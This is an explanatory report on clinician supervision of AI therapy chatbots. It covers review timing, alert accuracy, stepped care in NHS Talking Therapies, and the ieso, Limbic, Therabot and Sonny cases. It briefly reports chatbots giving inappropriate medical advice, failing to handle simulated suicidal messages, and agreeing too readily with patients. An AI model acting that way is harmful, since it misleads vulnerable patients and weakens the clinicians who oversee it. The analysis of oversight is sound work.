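# How clinicians supervise AI therapy tools, and where supervision fails at scale

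## What it means for a clinician to supervise an AI therapy tool

AI therapy tools are programs that talk with people about their mental health and lead them through techniques that therapists use. Some are apps that anyone can download, and others reach patients through a clinic or a public health service. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a briefing for a medical informatics association, describes such chatbots as working "typically without real-time clinician involvement". Developers and health services often say that a clinician oversees the tool. This can mean very different arrangements, such as a psychologist reading every reply before the patient does, a nurse looking through transcripts once a week, or a duty clinician answering the phone when the software raises an alarm.

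### Scripted and generative chatbots

Older chatbots are scripted, meaning that their developers write every reply in advance and a decision tree determines which one appears. Woebot, which many regard as the first therapy chatbot, seems to have relied on scripts in its commercial form from its founding in 2017 until the app closed in 2025, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026). A clinician can do most of the supervision of a scripted chatbot before launch by reading every reply, removing the bad ones, and checking that every branch about suicide leads to a crisis line. The remaining risk is that the chatbot gives an otherwise harmless reply at the wrong moment.

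Generative chatbots run on a large language model, a program that composes new text from statistical patterns in its training data. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers cannot fully anticipate what such a model will write. A clinician therefore cannot read all of its possible replies in advance. Before a trial of an experimental generative version of Woebot, the developers tested it with up to 42 invented users and found no reply that broke their rules. Such testing helps, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to test.

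Many systems mix the two designs. The experimental Woebot first searched a library of approved text for an answer and used the model to fill the gaps, with automatic filters on both the user's message and the reply. A Belgian research chatbot bypassed its language model when the user raised a high-risk topic, and displayed prewritten text that pointed to crisis lines. Using more fixed text lets a clinician check more of the conversation beforehand, but it also makes the conversation stiffer. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 meta-analysis, describes rule-based systems as weak at understanding what users mean, which often hinders a working bond with users.

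### The therapy and the questionnaires

Most of these tools deliver some form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). According to NHS Wales' *Cognitive Behaviour Therapy (CBT)*, the therapy is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings, physical sensations and actions affect one another, so negative thoughts can trap a person in a cycle. The therapist helps the patient break a current problem into smaller parts and change the patterns of thinking and behaviour that keep it going.

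Two short questionnaires track whether the patient is getting better. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Item 9 covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Someone with a low total can still give a worrying answer to it, so a service that monitors only totals will miss some people at risk.

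The GAD-7 is the equivalent questionnaire for anxiety, with seven questions on the same scale and a total between 0 and 21. The thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety are 5, 10 and 15, and Georgetown University's *Anxiety* recommends further evaluation for scores of 10 or more.

Researchers validated instruments like these with fixed wording in a fixed order. A generative chatbot that paraphrases the items or scatters them through a chat may measure something slightly different. Golden and Aboujaoude would treat such scores as provisional until someone compares the two formats directly.

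### Supervising a therapist, supervising software

In psychotherapy, "supervision" has an older and narrower meaning, in which an experienced clinician regularly meets a therapist to review cases and give feedback on the therapist's work. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, has several layers of oversight in addition to these meetings. Its psychological wellbeing practitioners, who mainly deliver guided self-help, must pass an accredited course, and Skills for Health's *PWP Curriculum 4th Edition* (2022) requires trainees to submit a recording of a session with a real patient. The University of Sheffield's *PWP Supervisor's Handbook* (2023) distinguishes case management supervision, which covers the trainee's caseload, from clinical supervision, which develops skills. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Manual* (2018) requires qualified practitioners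 to maintain an individual registration with a professional body, partly to assure the public that they have met core standards of professional and ethical behaviour. Practitioners who lose their registration can no longer do the job.

Nobody in this arrangement listens to every session. Robert Levenson, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, notes that supervisors often double-check the work of trainees but that this is "rare after formal training ends". So reading only a small part of what a chatbot writes is not wrong in itself. But the light checking of human therapists relies on other safeguards: years of training, a therapist who recognises when a case is going badly and tells the supervisor, and a licence the therapist can lose.

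Software comes without those supports. A chatbot's hard cases reach a person only if a developer has built a detector for them. The chatbot also has no licence. In the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), a work group of American psychologists observes that a model has "nothing at stake" in the outcome, even when it has a full transcript of the patient's sessions. The group therefore leaves final responsibility with the human professional, whatever informed the decision.

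Correcting a chatbot also differs from correcting a therapist. A therapist who learns in supervision that she reassures patients too quickly can do better the next morning. When a chatbot has the same habit, the clinician usually has to get a developer to change the instructions, the model or a filter, and the habit can recur with every patient until then. However, one good fix reaches all patients at once.

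The American Academy of Arts and Sciences suggests that if a chatbot counts as therapy, its supervisor is a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages adverse events; without such a clinician, the chatbot resembles an over-the-counter medicine. The experts whom the Academy consulted disagreed about how long this supervision will be needed. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth ran the trial of a generative chatbot called Therabot, says the amount of oversight should depend on the evidence of safety and that no generative system is ready to work alone. The law professor Hank Greely would put the burden of proof on developers and drop the requirement if they met it. Arthur Kleinman always wants a human in the loop, because nobody has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. That is a good argument for having outsiders measure the results,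 but a weaker one for putting a clinician in each conversation.

### Before, during or after

A clinician can review a chatbot's reply at three moments.

The clinician can approve, edit or discard a reply before it is sent. Only review before sending can keep a harmful message from reaching the patient. But it also makes the patient wait for the clinician to read each reply, and limits the conversation to the clinician's working hours, which removes much of a chatbot's appeal to someone who is awake at two in the morning.

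A clinician can watch a conversation live and interrupt, take over or end the session. If the tool sends a bad reply, the patient will already have read it when the clinician steps in, though perhaps only a minute earlier.

A clinician who supervises after the conversation reads a transcript hours or days later. The clinician can still phone the patient to correct bad advice, but a review on Monday may come too late for someone who wrote about suicide on Friday night. Late review may well be the best way to catch slower faults, such as a chatbot agreeing with everything the patient believes, because the pattern shows only across many messages.

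These arrangements are either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. Human-in-the-loop means that a person must review or approve each output before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts on its own while people watch its performance and deal with selected cases. Live monitoring and later review are both human-on-the-loop, even when someone reads every line, because the reply goes out without anyone's approval. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, and give conversations with patients as a typical case of human-on-the-loop. No member of the clinical team is present in each conversation, so checking every reply before delivery may not be feasible.

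Other writers use "in the loop" much more loosely. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster et al., 2026) reserves "therapist-in-the-loop" for systems that function autonomously with minimal supervision, nearly the opposite of the strict sense.

Supervision is described so loosely that accounts of the Therabot trial leave unclear whether staff reviewed messages before or after participants read them. Golden and Aboujaoude write that clinicians reviewed all messages beforehand. Olisaeloka and colleagues call the trial's human-in-the-loop approach the most rigorous in their sample, but they also count thirteen times when staff had to make corrections, for example after inappropriate medical advice, which makes sense only if participants had already read the replies. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions only that researchers evaluated conversations,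 not when. The trial is much stronger evidence about the model itself if staff corrected replies afterward than if clinicians screened every message first.

### Alerts, misses and false alarms

When people can't read everything, software has to pick out the conversations they should review. An alert is an automatic notice that a conversation or a questionnaire answer may need a person's attention. Escalation means passing a case from the software to a person, or from one person to a more qualified one.

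Three numbers describe how well a detector does this, and they can be calculated from real PHQ-9 results. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 primary care patients without seeing their PHQ-9 scores and diagnosed major depression in 41. If a score of 10 or more counts as an alert, the patients divide as follows.

| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 or more (alert) | 36 | 67 | 103 |
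| Score below 10 (no alert) | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 36 of 41 (88%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 472 of 539 (88%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases, here only 36 of 103 (35%). Raising the threshold to 15 would increase positive predictive value to about half but reduce sensitivity to 68%.

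Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common true cases are. Suppose a detector with the same 88% sensitivity and specificity screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 involve real risk. It flags 88 of the risky ones and 1,188 of the safe ones, so about 7% of its alerts are correct. Real rates can be lower. Golden and Aboujaoude cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, roughly one alert in ninety would be correct.

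Reviewers facing such odds are prone to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they become frequent, repeated or mostly false. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A tired reviewer can do both in one afternoon, dismissing the alerts on the screen without checking them and assuming that everything without an alert is fine.

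### How common oversight is

The best overview is a scoping review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, published in May 2026, which maps the existing research without pooling the results. The team screened 1,899 records and kept 21 studies from eleven countries, all of generative chatbots built for mental health.

Safeguards inside the software were common, but human involvement during delivery was less so. Twelve of the studies reported fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on selected material such as therapy transcripts, and nine relied on written instructions to the model. The review describes seven tools with some human presence during delivery. In some, staff watched conversations as they happened, and in others, moderators looked at flagged content. In one, the research team only stayed in contact with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

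The studies reported even less about harm. Only two described a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what would count as an adverse event for a generative chatbot. Readers therefore can't tell from such studies how often a clinician would have been needed.

These counts need careful reading because several of the 21 were prototypes or design papers with no patients to monitor. One tested its chatbot only on simulated users, and the chatbot failed to respond properly to their suicidal messages. A study that does not mention monitoring may still have had some. The review also under-represents commercial products, whose makers may have unpublished safeguards. But five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so even where a clinician was monitoring, the trial left out many of the patients who most need it.

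Olisaeloka and colleagues think the ideal way to handle a crisis is for clinicians or trained staff to review conversations, but they doubt that manual review of every interaction can scale. They propose that classifiers sort the conversations and pass the risky ones to people.

### From conversation to correction

Once clinicians stop reading every conversation, oversight has five steps. First, a patient talks with the tool. Then a risk classifier, a questionnaire score, a random draw or the patient pressing a help button selects the conversation for review. A clinician judges it. Someone acts on that judgment, perhaps by phoning the patient or changing the treatment. Finally, someone corrects the system to make the same failure less likely.

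A risky conversation leads to help only if selection, judgement and action all succeed, so their success rates multiply. If a detector selects 88% of risky conversations, a reviewer recognises 90% of those, and a team reaches 80% of those patients in time (the last two figures are invented), help arrives in about 63% of cases, even though no single rate looks alarming. A company that reports only its detector's sensitivity is therefore reporting on just one of the five steps.

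Poursoltan and colleagues list what a health system could record when a chatbot talks to its patients: what triggered each escalation, which escalations came late or never happened, what staff did next and what happened to the patient. The last step is to make changes, and their options include rewriting the escalation rules, narrowing what the chatbot may discuss and adding staff.

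## Stepped care and blended therapy: supervision built into treatment

Mental health services had ways to sort patients, escalate difficult cases and check results long before they were offered chatbots. In stepped care, most patients start on the least intensive treatment likely to help and move up if they do not improve. Patients fill in questionnaires at every appointment and a supervisor routinely looks at the scores, so supervision doesn't depend on anyone raising an alarm. Two companies, ieso and Limbic, have tested AI tools with NHS patients, and both relied on parts of this system.

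### How a patient moves through NHS Talking Therapies

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression manual*, first issued in 2018 and updated in March 2024, sets the rules for England's service. Every patient begins with an assessment by a trained clinician, who identifies the main problem, asks about risk and agrees a treatment with the patient. Software may collect some answers beforehand, but NHS England wants no one to decide on the main problem until a clinician has completed the full assessment. Professionals tend to recognise depression but miss an underlying anxiety disorder, so assessors are supposed to screen for every condition the service treats.

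People with milder depression and some anxiety disorders usually start with low-intensity treatment. This is mostly guided self-help with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, over six to eight 35-minute sessions, according to ACAT's *CAT in NHS Talking Therapies Services*, a page from a British association of therapists. The next step is high-intensity therapy, a longer course with a therapist trained in a full treatment such as CBT. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder should go straight to high-intensity therapy, because the evidence for low-intensity treatment of those conditions is weak. NHS England warns services not to make patients try low-intensity treatment first when they clearly need high-intensity therapy, since this uses more therapist time in the end.

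At every session, patients complete an anxiety questionnaire, the PHQ-9 and a short scale of everyday functioning. Earlier services usually measured symptoms only at the start and end of treatment. Many people left without warning and had no final score. They tended to have done worse, so leaving them out made the services look better than they were. Now the service can use the latest score when someone leaves, and it has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment. A company that reports results only for users who finish its programme introduces the same bias as the earlier services.

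Decisions based on the scores use two sets of thresholds. A patient counts as a clinical case, or meets "caseness", if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. A change in score counts as reliable, meaning larger than the questionnaire's normal random variation, if it is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. The invented patients below show how the two sets interact.

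| PHQ-9, start to end | GAD-7, start to end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 8 | 13 to 6 | Reliable recovery: large change, no longer a case |
| 17 to 11 | 13 to 9 | Reliable improvement, but still a case |
| 11 to 9 | 9 to 7 | Recovery only: no longer a case, but the change may be noise |
| 17 to 16 | 13 to 12 | No reliable change, still a case |
| 12 to 18 | 10 to 11 | Reliable deterioration |

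Patients who still meet caseness after low-intensity treatment should get at least one full course of high-intensity treatment. This applies to both the second and fourth patients in the table, so someone who has improved a good deal can still move up. After a review during treatment, a patient can also move up earlier, move down to a lighter treatment, or leave the service. The clinician makes these decisions with a supervisor, using the scores as a guide rather than an automatic rule.

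### How many people move up, and what it costs them

A rough figure comes from Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*. To find comparison patients for a small study, they extracted the records of 9,540 people in four services who had started with one-to-one low-intensity treatment. About 31% of them (2,934) went on to at least one high-intensity session. This isn't a national rate, and the share among all low-intensity patients may well be lower, because the records left out everyone who started in a group or online, as well as patients with generalised anxiety disorder, who needed high-intensity treatment less often in these services.

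Moving up a step usually means a new therapist and often another wait. To avoid this, Thew and colleagues had ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity techniques treat 43 patients, switching between the two as needed. (They call this "blended" treatment, but it has nothing to do with digital work.) Their patients needed about 11 sessions on average, against 15.5 for matched patients who changed therapist, and finished in 148 days instead of 269. Reliable recovery was 54.1% against 44.7%, and somewhat more of the study's patients got reliably worse, but both differences could be due to chance in so small a study. The comparison suggests that the handover takes a lot of time. Patients who move up from an AI tool face the same problem, because they also have to start again with someone who doesn't know them.

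Some patients never move from online to face-to-face therapy, even when they qualify for it. In *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Stepped Care for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, Worm-Smeitink, Janse and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 363 Dutch patients to face-to-face CBT or to one of two versions of stepped care that began online. Patients who were still severely fatigued or disabled after the online course could have face-to-face sessions, and therapists were trained to encourage them to accept. About half of those who met the criteria did not continue. Average results were still no worse than with face-to-face therapy from the start, within the researchers' preset margin. But a service that assumes everyone its rule selects for more care receives it could overestimate the number who do by a factor of two.

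### The weekly case review

NHS England asks for at least an hour of individual supervision each week with someone trained to supervise. For wellbeing practitioners, this hour is case management supervision, and they also have group sessions on clinical skills. The discussion starts with the questionnaire scores and how they have changed. Difficult cases get more time, but over several weeks the discussion should cover every current patient, "not just those that a supervisee or supervisor selects for discussion".

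NHS England considers 18 to 20 hours of patient contact a week appropriate for a full-time practitioner and advises against more. If all of that time went to 35-minute sessions, the practitioner would hold 31 to 34 sessions a week. If each patient came weekly, a supervisor who tried to cover everyone in a one-hour meeting would have less than two minutes per patient. Spreading the reviews over four weekly meetings would allow nearly eight minutes each. These figures are only a guide, because practitioners also do assessments and see some patients less often. The discussion starts from scores because time is so limited. A supervisor can take in a graph in seconds, but eight minutes is not enough to read a transcript.

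This form of supervision has American roots. The *Supervisors manual Reach Out*, a set of training materials for supervisors of wellbeing practitioners, credits early work by Wayne Katon and Greg Simon at the University of Washington. Katon also helped develop collaborative care, a way of treating depression in general practice. A care manager, often a nurse, keeps in regular contact with patients and enters their scores in a register of everyone under treatment. A psychiatrist, who never meets most of the patients, goes through the register with the care manager, usually every week, and they spend most of the time on patients who are not improving. The psychiatrist suggests a change, such as a different dose or a course of therapy, and the family doctor decides whether to prescribe it.

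The best-known trial is by Unützer, Katon and colleagues (2002), in *Collaborative Care Management of Late-Life Depression in the Primary Care Setting*. They randomly assigned 1,801 older patients to collaborative care or usual care. After a year, depressive symptoms had fallen by at least half in 45% of the patients in collaborative care and 19% of those in usual care. The trial doesn't show how much of this large difference came from the psychiatrist's review, the care manager's calls, or more treatment in general.

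A register helps a care manager notice when a patient stops answering, because the patient stays on the list with a blank where the latest score should be. The care manager can then call the patient. An alert system that reacts only to worrying messages would not alert the care manager to this.

### Whether scores catch what clinicians miss

Measuring patients' progress is useful because therapists often can't tell which patients are getting worse. In *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) asked therapists at a university counselling service to predict which of their clients would end treatment worse than they began. The therapists knew the outcome questionnaire and knew that about 8% of clients usually deteriorate. They expected only three of 550 clients to get worse. In fact 40 did, including only one of the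 three. An algorithm that compared each client's scores with the usual course of recovery identified 36 of the 40.

The therapists had a sensitivity of 2.5%, compared with 90% for the algorithm. Inexperience or ignorance of the odds can't easily explain this. More likely, therapists are reluctant to predict failure for someone they are trying to help, and they may see a bad week as a normal part of therapy. The result is from one service, and an algorithm that warns this readily will also warn about many clients who would have been fine. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to rely on the treating clinician to notice deterioration unaided, whether the patient is talking to that clinician or to a machine.

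Telling therapists how their patients are doing helps only a little. *Using Progress Feedback to Improve Outcomes and Reduce Drop-Out, Treatment Duration, and Deterioration* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients, in which some therapists received regular reports of their patients' scores and others did not. The reports improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, or slightly under one point on a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of six points. The effect was hardly any larger (0.17) for patients whose scores showed that they were "not on track", the people such warnings are for. Feedback also reduced dropout somewhat.

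A trial in the English service, *Feedback-Informed Treatment Versus Usual Psychological Treatment for Depression and Anxiety* (Delgadillo et al., 2018), found much the same. It randomly assigned therapists in eight NHS services to work with or without automatic warnings, and followed 2,233 patients. Among patients who went off track, those whose therapists got warnings ended up about one point better on the PHQ-9, an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Therapists in both groups were already collecting scores at every session, so the trial measured the effect of adding warnings to a service that already looks at scores.

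An algorithm can have 90% sensitivity and still produce an average benefit of about one point, because a therapist who gets a warning learns that the treatment isn't working, but not why or what would work better. The therapist still has to believe the warning, find the obstacle and have something else to offer. Stepped care at least provides an obvious next step. A chatbot company that sends clinicians excellent warnings but gives them no time to respond or alternative treatment to offer should probably expect a smaller benefit than these trials found.

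Scores can also mislead. Many people with disabling social anxiety score below the GAD-7 threshold because the questionnaire has no questions about feared social situations. NHS England gives another example from post-traumatic stress disorder. A patient may report fewer intrusive memories because treatment is working, or because they have become better at avoiding reminders. The total score improves in both cases, and a clinician can tell them apart only by looking at the separate answers or asking the patient.

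Scores perform worst at predicting suicide. Four out of five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated "low risk" at their most recent contact. Most patients are rated low risk, so even a fairly good test would leave many deaths in that group, but a reassuring answer is still not grounds to do nothing. NHS England tells clinicians to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk and to make a safety plan with everyone. A worrying answer always deserves attention. When patients fill in questionnaires online before an appointment, the service must have a way to spot signs of risk or deterioration and act on them, even if the patient misses the appointment.

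### What the clinician does in guided and blended therapy

In guided digital therapy, the patient works through a structured online programme and a clinician reads the work and sends feedback. In blended therapy, the patient meets with a clinician and does digital work between sessions. In both, the clinician sees part of what the patient does, and the programme's design determines which part.

NHS Talking Therapies offers guided online programmes for several conditions. A trained clinician must assess patients before they start one. Patients then learn much of the content from the online material, while a clinician keeps in touch by phone, secure message or video to encourage them and clear up misunderstandings. NHS England considers the results of some of these programmes comparable to those of face-to-face therapy, with less therapist time. It also tells services to keep waiting times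 short for every option, so that nobody chooses the digital one just to avoid a queue.

The Dutch fatigue trial describes the clinician's routine in more detail, because Worm-Smeitink and colleagues compared two versions of it. In the first, the therapist asked for a progress report every week for four weeks, then every two weeks for eight weeks, and later as rarely as every three weeks if the patient was doing well. The therapist replied by email, mainly to get the patient to put the exercises into practice, and sent a reminder if no report came. In the second, the therapist wrote only when the patient asked for advice, and nobody sent reminders. All the patients had already met their therapist in person during the diagnostic sessions. The trial is dated as advice on treating chronic fatigue, because its programme steadily increased activity, whereas the current NHS manual lists energy management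 and CBT for managing symptoms.

Both online versions reduced fatigue about as well as face-to-face CBT. Median therapist time per patient, including any later face-to-face sessions, was a little over eight hours with scheduled feedback and about seven and a half with feedback on demand, compared with 12 hours for face-to-face treatment. The difference between the two online versions may be chance. Regular check-ins seem to add little to the average improvement in fatigue, but the average can't show whether a few patients stopped reporting in and came to harm, and a trial with 121 people in each group is too small to find out. Scheduled feedback is safer in one respect, because the therapist notices when a report doesn't arrive.

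*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) combined individual patient records from 39 trials to compare guided and unguided programmes. At the end of treatment, people in guided programmes scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people in unguided ones, but the researchers found no clear difference after six and twelve months. People with mild symptoms did about as well alone, while those with moderate or severe depression gained more from guidance. This supports stepped care, in which a service concentrates its clinicians' time on the people who are more ill. It also means that a company can't take good results from mildly affected users as evidence that its product works unsupervised for everyone.

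It is less clear who should provide the guidance. Karachaliou (2024) treats the benefit of supported online therapy as established but the type of supporter as an open question. The study compared support from wellbeing practitioners and non-clinicians in two NHS-commissioned services. The answer matters greatly for cost, because if trained non-clinicians can make the encouraging phone calls, clinicians can keep their hours for assessment and risk. The ieso programme was organised this way.

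### The ieso study

ieso is a British company that provides CBT to NHS patients by typed messages, with a human therapist at the other end. It also developed an app in which a chatbot leads people with generalised anxiety through a CBT programme. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, report how 299 adults fared with it between October 2023 and May 2024. The company funded the study, and nearly all of the researchers work for it.

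The chatbot was largely scripted. Accredited clinicians wrote the material in advance, and AI models interpreted what participants typed to choose a reply. The software composed new text only in a few specific places. The programme had 16 sessions in six modules, and participants had nine weeks to finish.

A clinician assessed every participant before the programme started, in a typed conversation that averaged 66 minutes. Participants then dealt mostly with the app and with research coordinators, who phoned everyone once a fortnight and sent weekly reminders to those who had fallen behind. Each module began with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. A worrying score, or a worrying remark to a coordinator, went to a clinician, who could contact the participant for a fuller risk assessment. Participants could also ask to see a clinician at any time, and everyone could have a final appointment.

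Palmer and colleagues do not mention any alarm triggered by what people typed to the chatbot. The team monitored safety through questionnaires and phone calls, but questionnaire completion fell as people lost interest, from 284 participants at the first check-in to 113 at the sixth. If someone had stopped opening the app, the fortnightly call was the team's main way to learn that something was wrong. The paper does not report how many risks the scores or calls identified, or how quickly a clinician responded, so readers cannot judge from it how well the monitoring worked.

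The researchers picked comparison patients from existing NHS records, without randomisation, and matched them to participants on anxiety and depression scores, age and whether they had a chronic physical illness. One group had been waiting for treatment, another had received face-to-face CBT from an NHS trust in Dorset, and a third had received ieso's own typed CBT. The table gives the average fall in GAD-7 scores. The "completers" are the 169 participants who got through at least half the programme and filled in the final questionnaires, together with their matched patients.

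| | Completers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| ieso programme | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Waiting list | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Face-to-face CBT | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Typed CBT | 7.5 | 6.6 |

The team decided beforehand to call the programme "noninferior" to human therapy if it was clearly no more than 1.8 points worse. Among completers, it met this standard against both kinds of therapy. Among all participants, it met the standard against face-to-face CBT but not against typed CBT, where the human therapists did 1.2 points better. The researchers describe that result as "approaching significance", which is too favourable a description. The plausible range for the difference was 0.4 to 2.0 points, so typed therapy was probably somewhat better.

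The result for everyone deserves more weight than the result for completers, because people who finish a programme are often those for whom it is working. The face-to-face comparison was also flawed because the Dorset records did not show who had completed treatment. The "completers" there could include people who gave up after two sessions, which makes the app look better by comparison. Matching on four characteristics can't remove other differences between the groups. All the ieso participants had volunteered to try an app and could earn up to £60 in vouchers, and about two thirds had a university degree. Palmer and colleagues call for a randomised trial.

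The study excluded many people, including anyone with a PHQ-9 score of 16 or more, a significant risk of harm, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder, a psychotic or personality disorder, autism, an intellectual disability or a recent change in psychiatric medication. These precautions are sensible, but they limit how widely the safety result applies. No serious adverse events occurred among the 299 participants, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and that estimate applies only to people whom a clinician had already judged to be at low risk. Clinicians withdrew ten participants because the programme did not suit them or they turned out to meet an exclusion criterion.

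The most quoted figure is 1.6 hours (97 minutes) of clinician time per participant. Palmer and colleagues compare this with a typical course of treatment in Britain, which is roughly eight appointments of 45 to 60 minutes, and conclude that the programme needs about a quarter of the time. In their data, the initial assessment accounts for 66 of the 97 minutes. Discharge appointments, which 173 people took up, average about 25 minutes across all participants. Appointments during the programme average only five minutes, because just 46 people had one.

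Most of the clinicians' work was therefore deciding who could safely start. A company trying to grow would be most tempted to automate this assessment, but without it the programme would admit a riskier group of people and give them the same five minutes of clinical attention. The 1.6 hours counts only time in sessions with participants. It omits the coordinators' fortnightly calls to 299 people and any time clinicians spent reviewing flagged cases before contacting participants. A health service that wanted these results would have to pay for all of this work.

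### Limbic Care in group therapy

The second NHS example is blended therapy. Limbic Care is an app that helps patients with the exercises CBT therapists set between sessions. It uses a language model, at the time OpenAI's GPT-4, to turn worksheets into conversations. In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) followed 244 patients in online CBT groups at five NHS Talking Therapies services. All of them could use the app, and 150 did. The other 94 did the same kind of homework on paper or in PDF files.

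The users' rate of reliable recovery was 21 percentage points higher than the other patients', and their dropout rate was 23 points lower. They also missed fewer sessions. The researchers adjusted for starting scores and for differences in gender and sexual orientation between the groups.

Habicht and colleagues could not adjust for patients' reasons for choosing the app. Someone who downloads an extra tool in the first week of therapy is probably more motivated, or less overwhelmed, than someone who doesn't, and such people tend to attend more sessions and recover more often anyway. The finding that heavier users did better is also weak, because a patient who quits the group in week two has little time to complete exercises. Some link between exercises and staying in treatment would therefore appear even if the exercises didn't help. The share of the app's users who worked on the materials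 fell from 79% in the first week to 19% in the sixth. The app may help, and the differences are large enough to justify the randomised trial the researchers propose, but this study can't separate the app's effect from existing differences between patients who chose it and those who didn't. Limbic funded the work, and most of the researchers were its employees or paid consultants.

The therapists and the company, Limbic, split the oversight. The treating clinicians ran the group sessions and decided which exercises each patient should do, and the app could not make treatment decisions of its own. Automatic safety checks ran on every conversation to block harmful replies and screen for risk. Limbic's research team monitored the conversations and the checks, and kept adjusting the checks.

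Habicht and colleagues don't say whether the treating clinicians could read the conversations or were told when the software detected a risk. They also don't report how many alerts there were or what happened after them. The clinicians saw their patients in the group every week and had the usual questionnaire scores, so they had other ways to notice a patient in trouble. But a patient might tell the app something they would never say in front of a group. In that case the people at Limbic could know more about the patient's state of mind than the therapist responsible for the treatment.

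## Supervised chatbots: who reads the conversations, and when

Limbic's staff monitored what patients told its app, but it is unclear from the published study whether the patients' own therapists could do the same. A supervised chatbot is one that converses with patients while a named clinician or clinical team can see the conversations and act on them. The term covers services as different as one in which a person sends every message and one in which therapists can open every conversation but may open none. It also matters whether the reader is the treating clinician, who is responsible for the patient's care, or a reviewing clinician, who checks conversations for safety or quality and often doesn't know the patient.

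### The Therabot trial: reading everything

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 received the chatbot and 104 were put on a waiting list. The app prompted participants daily for four weeks and stayed available for another four. After the first four weeks, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

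Staff read every reply, but accounts of the trial disagree about whether they did so before or after participants saw it. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reported that a person reviewed each message before it was sent. But according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog summary of the trial paper, trained staff supervised the replies "post-transmission" and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. The blog draws on the paper and fits the corrections that staff had to make, so the trial most likely tested replies that no one had screened before participants saw them.

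Staff stepped in 28 times. In 15 cases they did so for safety, such as when a participant expressed suicidal thoughts, and in the other 13 they corrected something the chatbot had said. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 altogether, so if Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. The rate per person looks less reassuring, since staff stepped in for about a quarter of participants if each intervention concerned a different participant. The 13 corrections include only the mistakes that staff recognised, and a habit such as agreeing too readily may never produce a single reply bad enough to correct.

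Reading every conversation suits a trial because enrolment is capped, the work ends on a known date, and participants agree in advance to have staff read what they write. It also lets researchers calculate an error rate without relying on a sample. Staff read all 27,000 replies and found 13 bad ones. If they had read only one conversation in fifty and found 13, they would know much less about the rest.

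Reading every conversation takes time. Participants spent just over six hours each with Therabot, or about 650 hours in total. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages and that this would be difficult to scale. Even full review could not help in the first moments of a crisis. When a user mentioned suicide or self-harm, the software pointed them to a crisis line, and any human response came afterwards.

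For later studies, Heinz and colleagues recommend comparing the chatbot with an active treatment and with the same amount of in-person therapy, and researching how chatbots could best support psychotherapy and for how long. These studies would show more clearly whether the chatbot works, but not how many conversations staff could safely leave unread. An easy first step would be to run an automatic detector over the conversations from a trial like this one and count how many of the staff's interventions it would have prompted. With only 28 interventions, the estimate would be rough but still more useful than a guess.

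### Approval before sending

Sonar, an American company, runs a texting service called Sonny for students at its partner schools. Software suggests each reply, and a staff member sends it, edits it or writes a different one. When *School Counselors Not Available?* (Jargon, 2025) appeared in the Wall Street Journal, Sonny was available to about 4,500 students in nine school districts. Six people covered the chats in shifts from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. Eastern time, so the service closed at 11 p.m. for students in California. These hours are a limitation for this group, because Sonar has since reported that 77% of its users write late at night or early in the morning.

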